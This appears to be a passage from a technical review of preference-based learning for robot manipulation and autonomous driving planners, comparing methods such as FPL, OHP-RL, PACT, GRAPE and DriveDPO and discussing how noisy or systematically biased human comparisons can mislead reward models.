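Torne and colleagues used a Franka arm and fine-tuned π0.5, an openly available vision-language-action model. They ran each method 20 times per task. These are the success rates:

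| Task | Imitating demonstrations | Also imitating successful practice runs | Overall comparisons | FPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 68% | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 15% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 10% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 33% | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 34% | 75% |

FPL beat the next best method, imitation of successful runs, by 38 percentage points on average. The gap is 33 points without the cube task, which tests whether a person can direct the robot to one of three bowls. The other methods had no good way to tell the robot which bowl the person had chosen, so they succeeded about one time in three, as expected by chance. The difference on folding shorts, 11 successes against 6 for the runner-up, could by itself be luck. The table-setting figures appear to include partial credit, because their margins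 of error are too small for 20 runs that either succeed or fail.

The comparison with overall judgements was set up in the older method's favour. For toast, people judged 295 pairs under FPL and gave 1,477 answers, about five per pair. They watched the videos once and then answered several questions, so each answer took roughly half as long as an overall comparison, though all the answers for a pair together took about 2.7 times as long. To match the number of answers, the researchers collected 1,492 overall comparisons, which must have taken people considerably longer than the FPL answers. The resulting policy still plated the toast only 10 per cent of the time, and a policy trained on overall answers for just the original 295 pairs never succeeded.

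People were less free to choose criteria than the method's name suggests. Annotators wrote their own for the toast task, but the researchers set them beforehand for the table and cube tasks. For the shorts task, the paper lists preset criteria in one place but says in another that annotators wrote their own. The results are therefore stronger evidence for using separate criteria than for letting people invent them.

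Training took little robot time by the standards of reinforcement learning. Each of the four tasks used between 128 and 400 practice runs, and three also started from 100 to 148 demonstrations.

### How much did the separate criteria matter?

Two further results, both only from simulation, complicate the explanation. In one task, a robot had to put bread and a can into the correct boxes, in the right order and without dropping them. FPL succeeded 84 per cent of the time, and a policy trained on the same number of overall comparisons succeeded 79 per cent of the time. That difference is well within the margin of error, so separate criteria added little on this task.

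The way the policy used the scores mattered far more. Torne and colleagues took FPL's own reward model, averaged its scores across the criteria, and trained a policy to imitate high-scoring runs more strongly than low-scoring ones. This policy succeeded only 18 per cent of the time, so a good reward model is evidently not enough if the training method cannot use it. They did not repeat this test on the real arm. There, the method that used overall comparisons did much worse than FPL, even though both used scores as instructions.

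The other simulated task was placing a nut on one of two pegs. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. When the goal was a fast placement on the right, FPL's policy took about 253 time steps, against roughly 390 for policies trained on overall comparisons. It combined the speed of the fast left-peg demonstrations with the destination of the right-peg ones. Policies trained on overall comparisons could also be redirected in this simple case with two destinations. When the target changed to the left peg, they reached it at least 96 per cent of the time, though more slowly than FPL's policy.

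### Asking during the task

FPL collects answers after the robot has finished, but in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) had the robot ask while it was working. The robot can offer two possible next actions at any moment, and the answer immediately changes what it does.

The program first learns policies for many versions of a task, such as pushing a cup to different places. In use, it keeps a probability for each version. It assumes that people judge the two actions by their regret, as in the model described earlier. The program then works out what an answer would be worth:

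value of asking = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

Suppose the cup is equally likely to belong on the left or on the right. Pushing it the correct way is worth 10 and the wrong way 2, so either push is worth 6 on average. A reliable answer raises this to 10, so asking is worth 4. Now suppose the cup must first go straight ahead, whichever side it belongs on. The answer would give just as much information, but it would not change the next action, so asking is worth nothing yet. The robot asks only when the value of asking exceeds a threshold the designer sets.

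The evidence from people comes from a driving simulator, where 22 participants rated how strongly they agreed that the method asked questions at important moments. They gave it 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.0 and 4.2 for two simpler rules. In a test with a real Fetch arm pushing a cup, a program that knew the goal answered the questions instead of a person. The researchers report that the arm reached the goal from starting positions that had worked in simulation, but they give no success rate. They also note that people may struggle to compare two small arm movements, and that the method assumes an immediate answer.

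People comparing the gaits of a walking exoskeleton don't have to judge them from video, because they are wearing the robot. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2020), Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues had wearers try different gaits and say which they preferred. Their algorithm, CoSpar, used the answers to pick the next gait, and wearers could also suggest improvements. In a small prototype study, it consistently found settings that the wearers liked. The system adjusted a few features of the gait, such as step length, instead of training a large network, so it could manage with few answers, which matters because each query requires more walking. *ROIAL* (2021), a later exoskeleton study, aimed to map a wearer's preferences across a range of gaits, not just find the best one.

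People can also give quick feedback in words. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) let people type corrections such as "move farther from the stove" after watching one movement of a real arm. Ten people tried both this and ordinary comparisons, with 20 queries each. Survey scores were 23.9 per cent higher for language, and each query took 11.3 per cent less time, even with the typing, because people had only one movement to watch. Nine people found language time-efficient and only one said the same of comparisons, but more people found comparisons convenient (eight, against six for language).

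The robot in this study chose its final movement from 32 recorded ones, so the study tested learning a preference but not the harder step of training a policy. The language method also needed 321 recorded movements and hundreds of sentences describing differences between them as preparation. Comparisons work without that preparation and can express a preference that the person cannot put into words.

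### Interventions as implied preferences

A person supervising a robot often takes the controls when the robot is about to go wrong. Two papers from 2026 treat each takeover as an implied preference for the person's action over the robot's. Neither method asks anyone for a comparison, so the results are evidence about corrections and only indirectly about pairwise comparisons.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store the person's action together with the action the robot was about to take. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues in the background, with a reward of 1 for completing the task. An extra term in the training pulls the policy towards the person's action and pushes it away from the rejected one:

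extra loss = g(s) × (distance to the person's action − distance to the rejected action)

The gate g(s) sets how strongly the correction counts in state s. In states where someone intervened, training moves the gate towards a logistic function of the estimated advantage of the person's action over the policy's current one. An advantage of 2 gives 0.88, equality gives 0.5, and a disadvantage of 2 gives 0.12. The correction therefore loses influence once the robot has found a better action. In other states, training pushes the gate towards zero, because nobody has expressed a preference there.

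The researchers compared OHP-RL with other ways of using interventions on a real Franka arm. After training, the arm worked without help:

| Method | Use of interventions | Pressing a bell | Pushing a ball | Moving a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Imitation only | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | Added to the experience for reinforcement learning | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | Reinforcement learning plus imitation | 100% | 46% | 66% |
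| OHP-RL | Reinforcement learning plus implied preferences | 100% | 70% | 68% |

The advantage is large for the ball and negligible for the sandbag. But when the supervisor only steered the arm away from danger, without moving it closer to the goal, OHP-RL's success with the sandbag fell to 52 per cent and SILRI's to 30 per cent. It seems safer to treat a takeover as a sign that the supervisor's action was better than the robot's than as an action to copy exactly.

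Training on preferences alone worked poorly. When Mo and colleagues removed the part of the policy's training based on the task reward, the success rate for pressing the bell fell from 100 to 34 per cent.

People also tend to intervene after a mistake has begun. If they rescue the run, reinforcement learning gives the mistake some credit for the success. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called PACT. A small network, trained on 20 demonstrations, estimates how far the task has progressed. If the estimate drops before the person intervenes, PACT marks that stretch as a mistake and lowers the value of the actions in it.

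The size of the reduction depends on how much higher the current value estimate is for the robot's action than for the person's correction. If the estimates are 0.8 and 0.5, the reduction is 0.3 at the end of the stretch. It is smaller for earlier actions, which are less likely to have caused the problem: 0.07 halfway through and 0.01 at the start. If the person's action already has the higher estimate, nothing changes.

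On five tasks with a real robot arm, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent for HIL-SERL, the only other method tested. Training took 63 minutes with PACT and 81 with HIL-SERL. On the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, PACT succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time and HIL-SERL 10 per cent.

For the marked stretches, PACT's value estimates were less accurate than HIL-SERL's on four of the five tasks. Compared with the rewards that actually followed, PACT's estimates were too low on all five tasks and HIL-SERL's were too high. Underestimating the value of a mistake apparently does less harm than overestimating it.

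Liu and colleagues describe the preference pairs as free, but that is true only if someone is already supervising. With PACT, people controlled the arm for 32 per cent of its steps. In an hour of training, a person would steer for about 20 minutes and have to watch for the rest. People can compare recorded runs later, when they have time.

### Fine-tuning large policies

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the vision-language-action model OpenVLA with a version of DPO that compares whole runs. The log-ratio for a run is the sum of the log-ratios of its actions, so the calculation is the same as for a chatbot's reply.

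A program ranked the runs instead of a person. A pretrained model divided each task into stages, and another wrote a cost function for each stage, for example to penalise coming close to an obstacle. The program scored each run by combining these costs with whether the run had succeeded and the probability the policy assigned to it. It then paired each of the best runs with each of the worst, so five of each would give 25 pairs. Including the policy's own probability is risky because it favours what the policy already tends to do.

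In 300 trials over 30 real tasks, GRAPE succeeded 50.3 per cent of the time, compared with 32.3 per cent for OpenVLA fine-tuned only by imitation and 39.3 per cent for a version that applied DPO to single steps. The overall gain over imitation on the real robot was therefore 18 percentage points. The gains of more than 50 per cent reported in the abstract are relative to the original success rate. In simulation, the relative gain over imitation was 46 per cent on one benchmark but only 7 per cent on another.

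Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, tested several successors to DPO on two real robot arms that folded trousers, sleeves and T-shirts. Like the flow-matching policies mentioned earlier, their policies do not directly give an action's probability, so training substitutes a measure of how accurately the network can remove noise added to a recorded movement. The preferred examples were demonstrations of one way of folding and the rejected examples were demonstrations of another, so here too nobody compared pairs of the robot's runs.

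Imitation averaged 0.56 out of 1 over nine folding tasks with ten runs each. Standard DPO averaged 0.55 and did worse than imitation on four of the nine tasks. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each example, averaged 0.66. The researchers' own method, RKO, extends KTO by giving more weight to good and bad examples that look alike. It averaged 0.69 and beat imitation on every task.

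Some of that improvement may come from extra data. All the policies learned from the same 60 preferred demonstrations per task, but the preference methods also used 60 rejected demonstrations and started from a policy trained on 100 demonstrations of a third way of folding. The imitation policy started from a policy trained on a separate folding task, which the researchers say made little difference.

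Scores may suit some skills better than comparisons. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) used 50 to 200 demonstrations to teach a real robot arm to peel fruit and vegetables. One expert then labelled the peel's thickness every half second, using six categories, and scored each whole peel for smoothness and continuity. A reward model learned to predict a weighted sum of the two ratings. A small second network learned to correct the original policy's movements, with more weight on the moments that had scored well.

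The original policy already succeeded in all ten trials on each of cucumbers, apples and potatoes. Fine-tuning improved performance by up to 40 per cent, though each test of it used only five trials. Labels on half-second pieces show where a peel went wrong, whereas a learner given only a comparison of two whole peels would have to guess. But all the labels came from one person using a fixed set of rules, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when cooks disagree about what makes a good peel.

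### Preferences in unfamiliar surroundings

A household robot would still have to apply what it has learned about a person after their kitchen is rearranged. The best evidence on this comes from simulation. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 312 tasks in which the goal stays the same but the preferred way of reaching it varies. A preference may concern the movement (keep away from the stove), the skill (hold the mug by its handle) or the choice of object (use a coaster, because this person protects the table). The robot receives the preference as a written instruction and learns to follow it from demonstrations rather than from comparisons.

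Its main score counts a preference only if the task also succeeds. Without special training, π0.5 scored 37.9 per cent. On preferences about movement, it completed 97.5 per cent of the tasks but scored only 24.4 per cent for satisfying the preference, so it mostly did the tasks in its usual way. Fine-tuning on demonstrations raised the overall score to 82.5 per cent, but the score fell to 28.4 per cent when the same tasks and preferences appeared in a new layout.

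Much of that drop came from failing the task itself, since the robot completed only 37.5 per cent of tasks in new layouts. For the same amount of data, demonstrations from more layouts helped more than extra demonstrations in the same layouts. After learning two preferences separately, the policy satisfied both at once in only 25 per cent of test runs. These results concern demonstrations, but a policy trained on comparisons from one kitchen may well have the same trouble in another. The hardware studies above barely tested this.

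### When do comparisons add to a success signal?

A robot can improve without preference data if it can detect whether it has succeeded. π*0.6 (2025), a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, works this way. Torne and colleagues write that its value function learns from successes, failures and the time remaining, and its policy learns which actions did better than expected.

In the simulated version of this idea, each step subtracts 1 point and failure subtracts 100. A run that will succeed in 50 more steps is worth about −50, and one that will fail after 50 steps is worth about −150. A run in which a robot sets a plate down gently is worth the same as one in which it drops the plate onto the table, if both count as successes and take equally long. A person comparing the two would see the difference at once. On the real table-setting task, policies that imitated successful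 runs put things in the right places but often dropped the plates.

Comparisons also help when successes are rare. A success signal scores two failed attempts the same, while a person can say that one got the bread into its box and the other got nowhere. In the simulated task with the bread and the can, the version based on success signals reached only 17 per cent, far below both FPL and the policy trained on overall comparisons. The researchers rebuilt only part of π*0.6 for this test, with a small network trained from scratch, and did not run it on the real arm. The result therefore shows the weakness of a sparse signal on one hard task, but does not measure how well the full π*0.6 works.

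If success is common and speed is the only other concern, a success detector and a clock may be enough, and they require almost no human time. A robot trained with HIL-SERL, which uses a success detector and occasional human takeovers, pressed the bell in 98 per cent of trials. Preferences could have improved almost nothing there, except perhaps how the arm approached the bell.

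## How well does it work for autonomous cars?

Training on human judgements has improved planners, the programs that choose a car's path, in simulators and on recorded scenes. The main published studies report no tests on public roads. The largest planners have learned mostly from ratings, examples or computed scores, and hardly at all from people comparing two drives.

Driving is a difficult case for this method. Two careful drivers may disagree about how much room to leave when merging, so there is no single right answer to learn. Serious errors are also so rare that a few hundred clips will probably not include one. If a merge goes wrong once in 10,000 attempts (an invented figure), 700 comparisons of two recorded merges have only a 13 per cent chance of including a failure. Experiments in traffic are dangerous, so researchers ask people to compare simulated or recorded scenes instead.

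### How people drive and how they want to be driven

An autonomous car could copy its owner's driving style. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether owners would like this. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a second session, they rode as passengers while the car drove in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that people would not recognise their own driving. After each of four tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car, people rated every style on seven-point scales.

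The researchers measured how defensive each style was using quantities such as the distance to the car in front. People preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Yet on each task, 80 to 93 per cent of them chose the style they believed was most like their own. They were often wrong, as 46 to 67 per cent failed to identify their own style. While watching a replay of their own driving, one person remarked that the car had left more room than they would have.

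The gap was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks. On the first task, several participants' own driving was more defensive than any of the other styles offered, and the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. The simulator gave no sensation of movement, which may have affected how people judged speed.

A larger survey of 352 people by Florida Atlantic University researchers also found that most wanted a car that drives like a less aggressive version of themselves, according to Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021). But people who misjudge their own driving style cannot reliably describe how a car should differ from it, a problem that comparisons avoid.

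### Adding a feature that nobody wrote

Comparisons can reveal individual tastes only if the reward model can represent them. With Sadigh's hand-written driving features, most people got nearly the same weights. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), Katz, Maleki and colleagues kept four such features (staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding the other car) and added a fifth, which a small neural network computed from the car's position, speed, heading and distance from the other car. They trained the network and the weights together on one person's answers, using the usual cross-entropy loss.

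Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of simulated drives for training and another 75 for testing. Adding the learned fifth feature made the test predictions more accurate for 14 of them, by between 2 and 21 per cent. The exception was the person whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best. The hand-written features alone produced almost identical drives for nearly everyone, but adding the learned feature made the drives vary from person to person. Nobody rated these personalised drives, so the study doesn't show whether passengers would be happier with them.

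Some of the learned rewards also produced unsafe or strange driving. One participant had chosen many clips in which the car went backwards, so the reward learned with the hand-written features produced a drive that began in reverse. With the fifth feature, every drive stayed on the road and avoided collisions except the one for the participant whose predictions had not improved.

Katz and colleagues also found that highly informative questions could be absurd. Choosing by information gain produced a query in which one car repeatedly hit another vehicle and the alternative was to leave the road and reverse. They therefore drew many sets of weights from the program's current estimate and looked for the two sets, w₁ and w₂, with the highest value of:

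p(w₁) · p(w₂) + μ · ‖w₁ − w₂‖

The first term favours sets of weights that the person could plausibly have, the second favours sets that differ from each other, and μ sets the balance between the two terms. The program showed the best drive for each set, so both options looked like something a driver might want.

### Preferences that change with the traffic

A driver may leave plenty of room until somebody cuts in, and then close the gap to stop it happening again. Under a single reward function, the second choice counts as an error. In 2019, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues tried to learn two reward functions for each person, one for each mood, and the rule for switching between them (*Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*).

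Separate comparisons cannot show a change of mood, so the researchers linked them. A first clip sets the scene. The person compares two ways in which it could continue, and then compares two continuations of the one they chose. If Φ lists the features of the clip the person has just seen, the program predicts their next mood by:

P(mood 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · Φ))

The program learns the weights α along with the weights of the two reward functions. In tests with simulated users it recovered all three, although the tests ran for hundreds of queries.

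The results were less clear with ten real people. They rated drives based on their learned weights above drives based on altered versions, but their ratings did not depend significantly on mood. For each person, the two reward functions were nearly the same, and their average scores differed by only 6 to 12 per cent. Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving allows little room for two distinct styles, and that the simulator may not have caused real frustration. There is better evidence that preferences depend on the driving task, which had a significant effect in the earlier study of driving styles. A reward model can represent the effect of the task through features of the traffic, without assuming moods.

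### Planners built on large networks

Newer planners are large networks that take in camera images, and sometimes laser scans, and produce a path for the next four or five seconds. Developers usually train them to imitate recorded human driving, then adjust them using feedback. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) worked with the carmaker Li Auto on a planner called TrajHF, described in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied direct preference optimization to driving in *DriveDPO*. *Poutine* (2025) and *VL-DPO* (2026) describe planners trained using scores that people gave to driving scenes from Waymo, a developer of autonomous cars.

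The names suggest that people compared drives, but the feedback used in training was different in every case:

| Planner | Who judged | What the planner learned from | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajHF, by Li and colleagues | Drivers, by example | Distance from an aggressive driver's path | Recorded scenes |
| DriveDPO, by Shang and colleagues | A program | Pairs built from computed scores | Recorded scenes and a driving simulator |
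| *Poutine* | Trained raters | Scores from 0 to 10 | Recorded scenes |
| *VL-DPO* | Trained raters and a vision-language model | The best-rated path, then machine-made pairs | Recorded scenes |

### Learning an aggressive style

To find scenes that reveal a driving style, Li and colleagues started with moments when a human driver had taken over from the car. They sorted these into six classes, such as "too conservative", and used them to define situations in which style matters, such as catching up with a slow cyclist. Rules then picked the moments when the driver began to act, and people checked a random sample. This produced 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, of which 3,835 were used for training.

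For each scene, the planner proposes eight paths. A path's reward is higher the closer it stays to the human driver's path, both on average and at the end. Training then makes a path more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Nobody ranks the eight paths, so the method is closer to imitation than to learning from comparisons.

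In the test, five professional annotators compared pairs of paths in 199 scenes without knowing which planner had produced which. They chose the path that better fitted an aggressive style or called the two equal. They rated TrajHF as good as the original planner or better 75 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for a version that only imitated the same clips. But ties count as successes in this measure, so an unchanged planner would score 100 per cent. The researchers had also picked scenes in which the original planner was far from the desired style, which favours any change in that direction.

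An aggressive planner particularly needs a safety test. Li and colleagues report a score of 94.0 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that replays recorded scenes and checks each path for collisions, progress and comfort. However, they appear to have tested the planner before training it on aggressive clips, so the score is weak evidence that the aggressive version is safe.

### Pairs built from safety rules

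Shang and colleagues started from a weakness of imitation, which can score a dangerous path the same as a safe one. Suppose a driver brakes hard behind a stopped car. A path that ends two metres short of the driver's and one that ends two metres beyond it are equally far from the driver's path, but only the second may hit the car.

Their training pairs therefore use the NAVSIM score, which a program computes for each path:

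score = C × D × (5P + 5T + 2F) / 12

C is for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, D for staying on the drivable area, P for progress, T for keeping enough time to avoid a collision, and F for comfort. Each ranges from 0 to 1. A path with a P of 0.8 and a 1 for everything else scores 0.92. A path with a C of 0 scores 0, however much progress it makes.

In each scene, the program samples 1,024 paths from the planner. The preferred path has the best combination of NAVSIM score and closeness to the human driver's path. The rejected path is the one closest to the human driver's path among those that score below 0.3. This trains the planner to distinguish paths that look alike but differ in safety. No person judged the pairs, which came from about 103,000 training scenes.

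This stage of training raised the average score on some 12,000 recorded test scenes from 88.8 to 90.0 out of 100. Training on pairs of the best and worst paths, which are easier to tell apart, raised it only to 89.3. Human drivers score 94.8. But DriveDPO failed most of the 220 short routes in Bench2Drive, a simulator in which the planner's own decisions determine what happens next. It succeeded 30.6 per cent of the time, and the next best planner 30.0 per cent.

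### Waymo's rated scenes

Waymo's dataset contains direct human judgements of driving in unusual situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company selected 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, software picked out about 0.1 per cent as unusual, and people kept 30 per cent of that. The scenes include roadworks, animals on the road and a person falling off a scooter.

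For each scene, an existing model proposes up to 64 paths and software narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12. A trained rater picks three, at least one of which must be good, and scores each from 0 to 10. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. The public ratings cover 479 scenes, or about 1,440 paths. Waymo keeps the ratings for the test scenes hidden.

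A new planner's path will rarely match a rated one exactly, so the benchmark allows some distance between them. If d is the distance divided by the permitted distance, the path gets:

rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

After five seconds, a car that started at 40 kilometres an hour or more can be up to 1.8 metres to the side of the rated path, or 7.2 metres ahead or behind, and still get the path's full rating. If the path is rated 10, a car 2.16 metres to the side gets 6.3. The final score is the average of the results at three and five seconds, with a minimum of 4.

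The planner in *Poutine* used this score as its reward in reinforcement learning and reached 7.99 on the hidden test. AutoVLA, which used distance from the recorded path as its reward, reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works better when the reward matches the raters' judgements. But the two planners also learned from different data, and a third, HMVLM, reached 7.74 without any reinforcement learning. Poutine also had the advantage of being trained on the measure used to grade it. Progress since then has been modest. A table in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (October 2026) places a planner with a score of 7.84 among the ten best published methods.

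*VL-DPO* comes closer to training on comparisons, although a vision-language model makes them. The planner first learns to imitate the path that people rated highest in each scene, then learns from the model's preference pairs by direct preference optimization. After both stages, it scored 11.9 per cent higher than the original planner and 4.1 per cent higher than the version trained only to imitate. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from imitating the paths people rated highest.

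### Can preferences keep a car safe?

A reward model that adds up features puts a collision and a late arrival on the same scale. Suppose a collision subtracts 50 points and each second saved adds 1. The car then scores higher on average if it takes a 10 per cent risk of a collision to save six seconds. A larger penalty reduces the risk the car will take for each second saved, but some saving in time will still outweigh some risk.

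People's answers are a poor guide to how large the penalty for a crash should be, because nearly everyone rejects a crash, and such one-sided answers show little about how much worse it is than the alternative. Clips also show only what happened, so a reckless merge that succeeds by luck can look quick and skilful. Some people give answers that no designer should follow. One participant in the 2018 driving study preferred hitting another car to leaving the road.

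Ratings can have the same problem. Under Waymo's standard deductions, a path with one safety fault scores 8, as does a path that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults, but the score can't fall below 4. A planner that scores 8 in 99 scenes and 4 in the hundredth, where it drives straight at a cyclist, still averages 7.96. The permitted distance of 7.2 metres is also longer than most cars, so a path could get full marks and end inside the vehicle in front.

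Engineers can use rules for safety and comparisons for style. A hard limit can exclude every path on which the car predicts a collision, however much time that path would save. The car then uses people's preferences to choose among the remaining paths, such as an early, gentle lane change or a later, quicker one.

DriveDPO applies part of this idea, because a collision cancels everything else in its training score. But the trained planner still picks the path to which it assigns the highest probability, and that can be a path that would have scored low in training. Its NAVSIM score for avoiding collisions was 98.5 out of 100, compared with 100 for human drivers. A hard limit requires a separate check on each path before the car follows it, and that check depends on how well the car detects what is on the road and predicts what others will do.

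Rules also need human examples or judgements to supplement them. When Shang and colleagues trained a planner on the safety scores alone, it made more progress than one that also imitated people, but its score for avoiding collisions was lower, at 95.3 against 97.9. In unusual scenes, the rules can be wrong. The supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026) gives the example of a car that leaves the road to avoid a collision. The NAVSIM score penalises this, but a human rater can recognise it as correct. A flock of birds is another difficult case, because it has no clear outline to measure distance from.

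The supplement also compares the ratings with a simulation in which other road users reacted to the car. In 82 per cent of cases, the path that raters scored highest did best in the simulation on measures such as collisions, progress and staying on the road. The path closest to the recorded drive did best in only 51 per cent. These results support the raters' judgement of the paths they saw, but do not test the formula that extends their scores to new paths.

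Safety and style also overlap, for example in how much room a car leaves when it passes a cyclist. A designer could set a minimum by rule and use comparisons to find out how much more room passengers would like.

### Evidence from public roads

None of these planners drove a real car in the published tests. Xu and colleagues used recorded scenes because simulating the car's sensors realistically would have taken too much computing, and Li Auto's comparison of driving styles also used recordings. The studies contain no evidence that any car in public use was trained on people's pairwise comparisons. Companies don't publish everything about how they train their planners, so this is only weak evidence that none of them uses such comparisons.

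Drivers' takeovers may be an easier source of preferences for cars already on the road. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites TakeAD, a method that uses experts' takeovers this way. But a takeover shows only that the driver wanted to intervene, and a nervous driver may take over from a car that was about to do the right thing.

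## When do people's comparisons mislead the system?

People's comparisons can mislead the system even when every answer is correct. In some of the worst cases, a reward model correctly predicted more than 90% of the answers, but the simulated robot trained with it still learned to do something useless. Wrong answers also do harm, though how much depends on the task.

### Wrong and random answers

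To measure the harm from mistakes, researchers need to know the correct answers, so they usually replace people with programs that make mistakes on purpose. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of such judges for two simulated walking robots and two simulated robot-arm tasks. One judge always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Each of the others departs from this in one way:

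| Judge | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Random | Follows the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it wavers when the clips are close |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time |
| Short-sighted | Gives each moment 0.9 times the weight of the next |
| Skipping | Refuses to answer if both clips are poor |
| Tie-calling | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close |

The short-sighted judge imitates people who remember the end of a clip best. When it scores a clip of 50 steps, the last ten make up 65 per cent of the score.

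Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and their rebuilt version of Christiano's method. Both did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tie-calling judges. On the four-legged robot, a judge that skipped poor pairs or called ties was more useful than one that always picked a winner. Both methods often performed poorly with the random and mistaken judges.

Wrong answers make some loss of information unavoidable. An answer that is wrong one time in ten carries only about half as much information as one that is always right. Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE the same allowance for random answers that Christiano's group had used, but the change made little difference on a walking task.

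Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that their paid annotators mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of pairs of gameplay clips. They then added errors to synthetic labels for nine games. Errors at that rate made little difference in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare. Most pairs in such a game are ties because neither clip contains any points. This makes the few informative answers matter more, which may explain the greater harm.

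Some of the errors in human answers were systematic rather than random. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Under the resulting reward model, the policy could sometimes earn more reward by missing the ball, because it then got an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators marked down clips in which the player died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the policy became passive. More answers of the same kind would only have fitted the reward model more closely to the wrong goal.

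Yang and colleagues checked two sets of human answers about a simulated robot hand handling a pen against the task's true reward. They found that 60 per cent of the answers in one set and 55 per cent in the other contradicted it, and they treat these contradictions as noise. In a separate test on a four-legged robot, all the preference-based methods they tried got worse as the share of wrong labels approached half.

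A person who flipped a coin would contradict the true reward only about half the time, so a rate of 60 per cent, if the sample is large enough, means that people were consistently judging by something else. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) suggests what that might be. Five volunteers compared clips of a robot, with each clip's true reward printed above it to help with close calls. In some pairs, most of them still chose the clip with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. An answer that counts as an error on a benchmark may therefore accurately reflect what the person wants.

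### Judging the outcome or the driving

Some apparent errors may come from the program's assumption about how people judge. The usual model assumes that they add up the reward in each clip. The alternative is that they judge by regret, or how far the actions fell short of the best ones available. If nothing is left to chance, the regret of a clip is:

regret = value of the starting position − (reward during the clip + value of the final position)

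The value of a position is the most reward the car can still earn from there. Suppose a passenger compares these two clips (the numbers are invented):

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Beside a large gap | Boxed in behind a lorry |
| Driving | Careless | Perfect |
| Value of the starting position | 8 | 2 |
| Reward during the clip | 3 | −1 |
| Value of the final position | 2 | 3 |
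| Regret | 3 | 0 |

Under the usual model, the difference of 4 in favour of A gives B a 2 per cent chance of being chosen. The regret model gives B a 95 per cent chance, because the car in B did as well as it could from a bad position. If the passenger does choose B, a program that uses the usual model raises the reward of whatever clip B contains, including crawling along behind a lorry, because the model had made that choice so unlikely.

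*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* used a simple delivery game to find out how people judge. A van moves around a grid, earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move deducts a point or two, and the grid also has coins and roadblocks. The researchers taught people the scoring, tested their understanding and removed those who did badly. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

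The regret model predicted people's answers better than the usual model did, but neither predicted them well. Guessing gives an average loss of 0.69 on these answers, while the usual model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The usual model typically gave the person's actual answer a 54 per cent chance and the regret model 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The choice of model mattered most when answers were scarce. The regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than the usual model with roughly 20 to 90 answers, but both always did with about 180 or more. However, the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the usual model, and without those pairs that model did worse than moving at random.

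*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program treats their answers as judgements of reward. The formula suggests that the mistake can be harmless. The fitted reward approximates the negative of each action's regret, which is 0 for the best action and below 0 for every other, so a policy that maximizes the total still chooses the best actions. But comparisons cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to every reward. If the constant makes the fitted reward slightly positive for the best actions, the car can collect more reward by making the drive last longer.

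Regret also deals better with luck. Suppose a car can wait, for a reward of 0, or overtake, which gains some points half the time and loses 10 the other half. A judge who looks only at outcomes and answers consistently will rank the lucky overtaking first, waiting second and the unlucky overtaking last, whether the possible gain is 9 points or 11. But overtaking is better on average only if the gain is more than 10. A judge who looks at the decision would prefer waiting when the gain is 9 and overtaking when it is 11, so the answers would show which policy is better. This works only if the judge knows the odds, which a passenger may not.

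### Teaching people to fit the model

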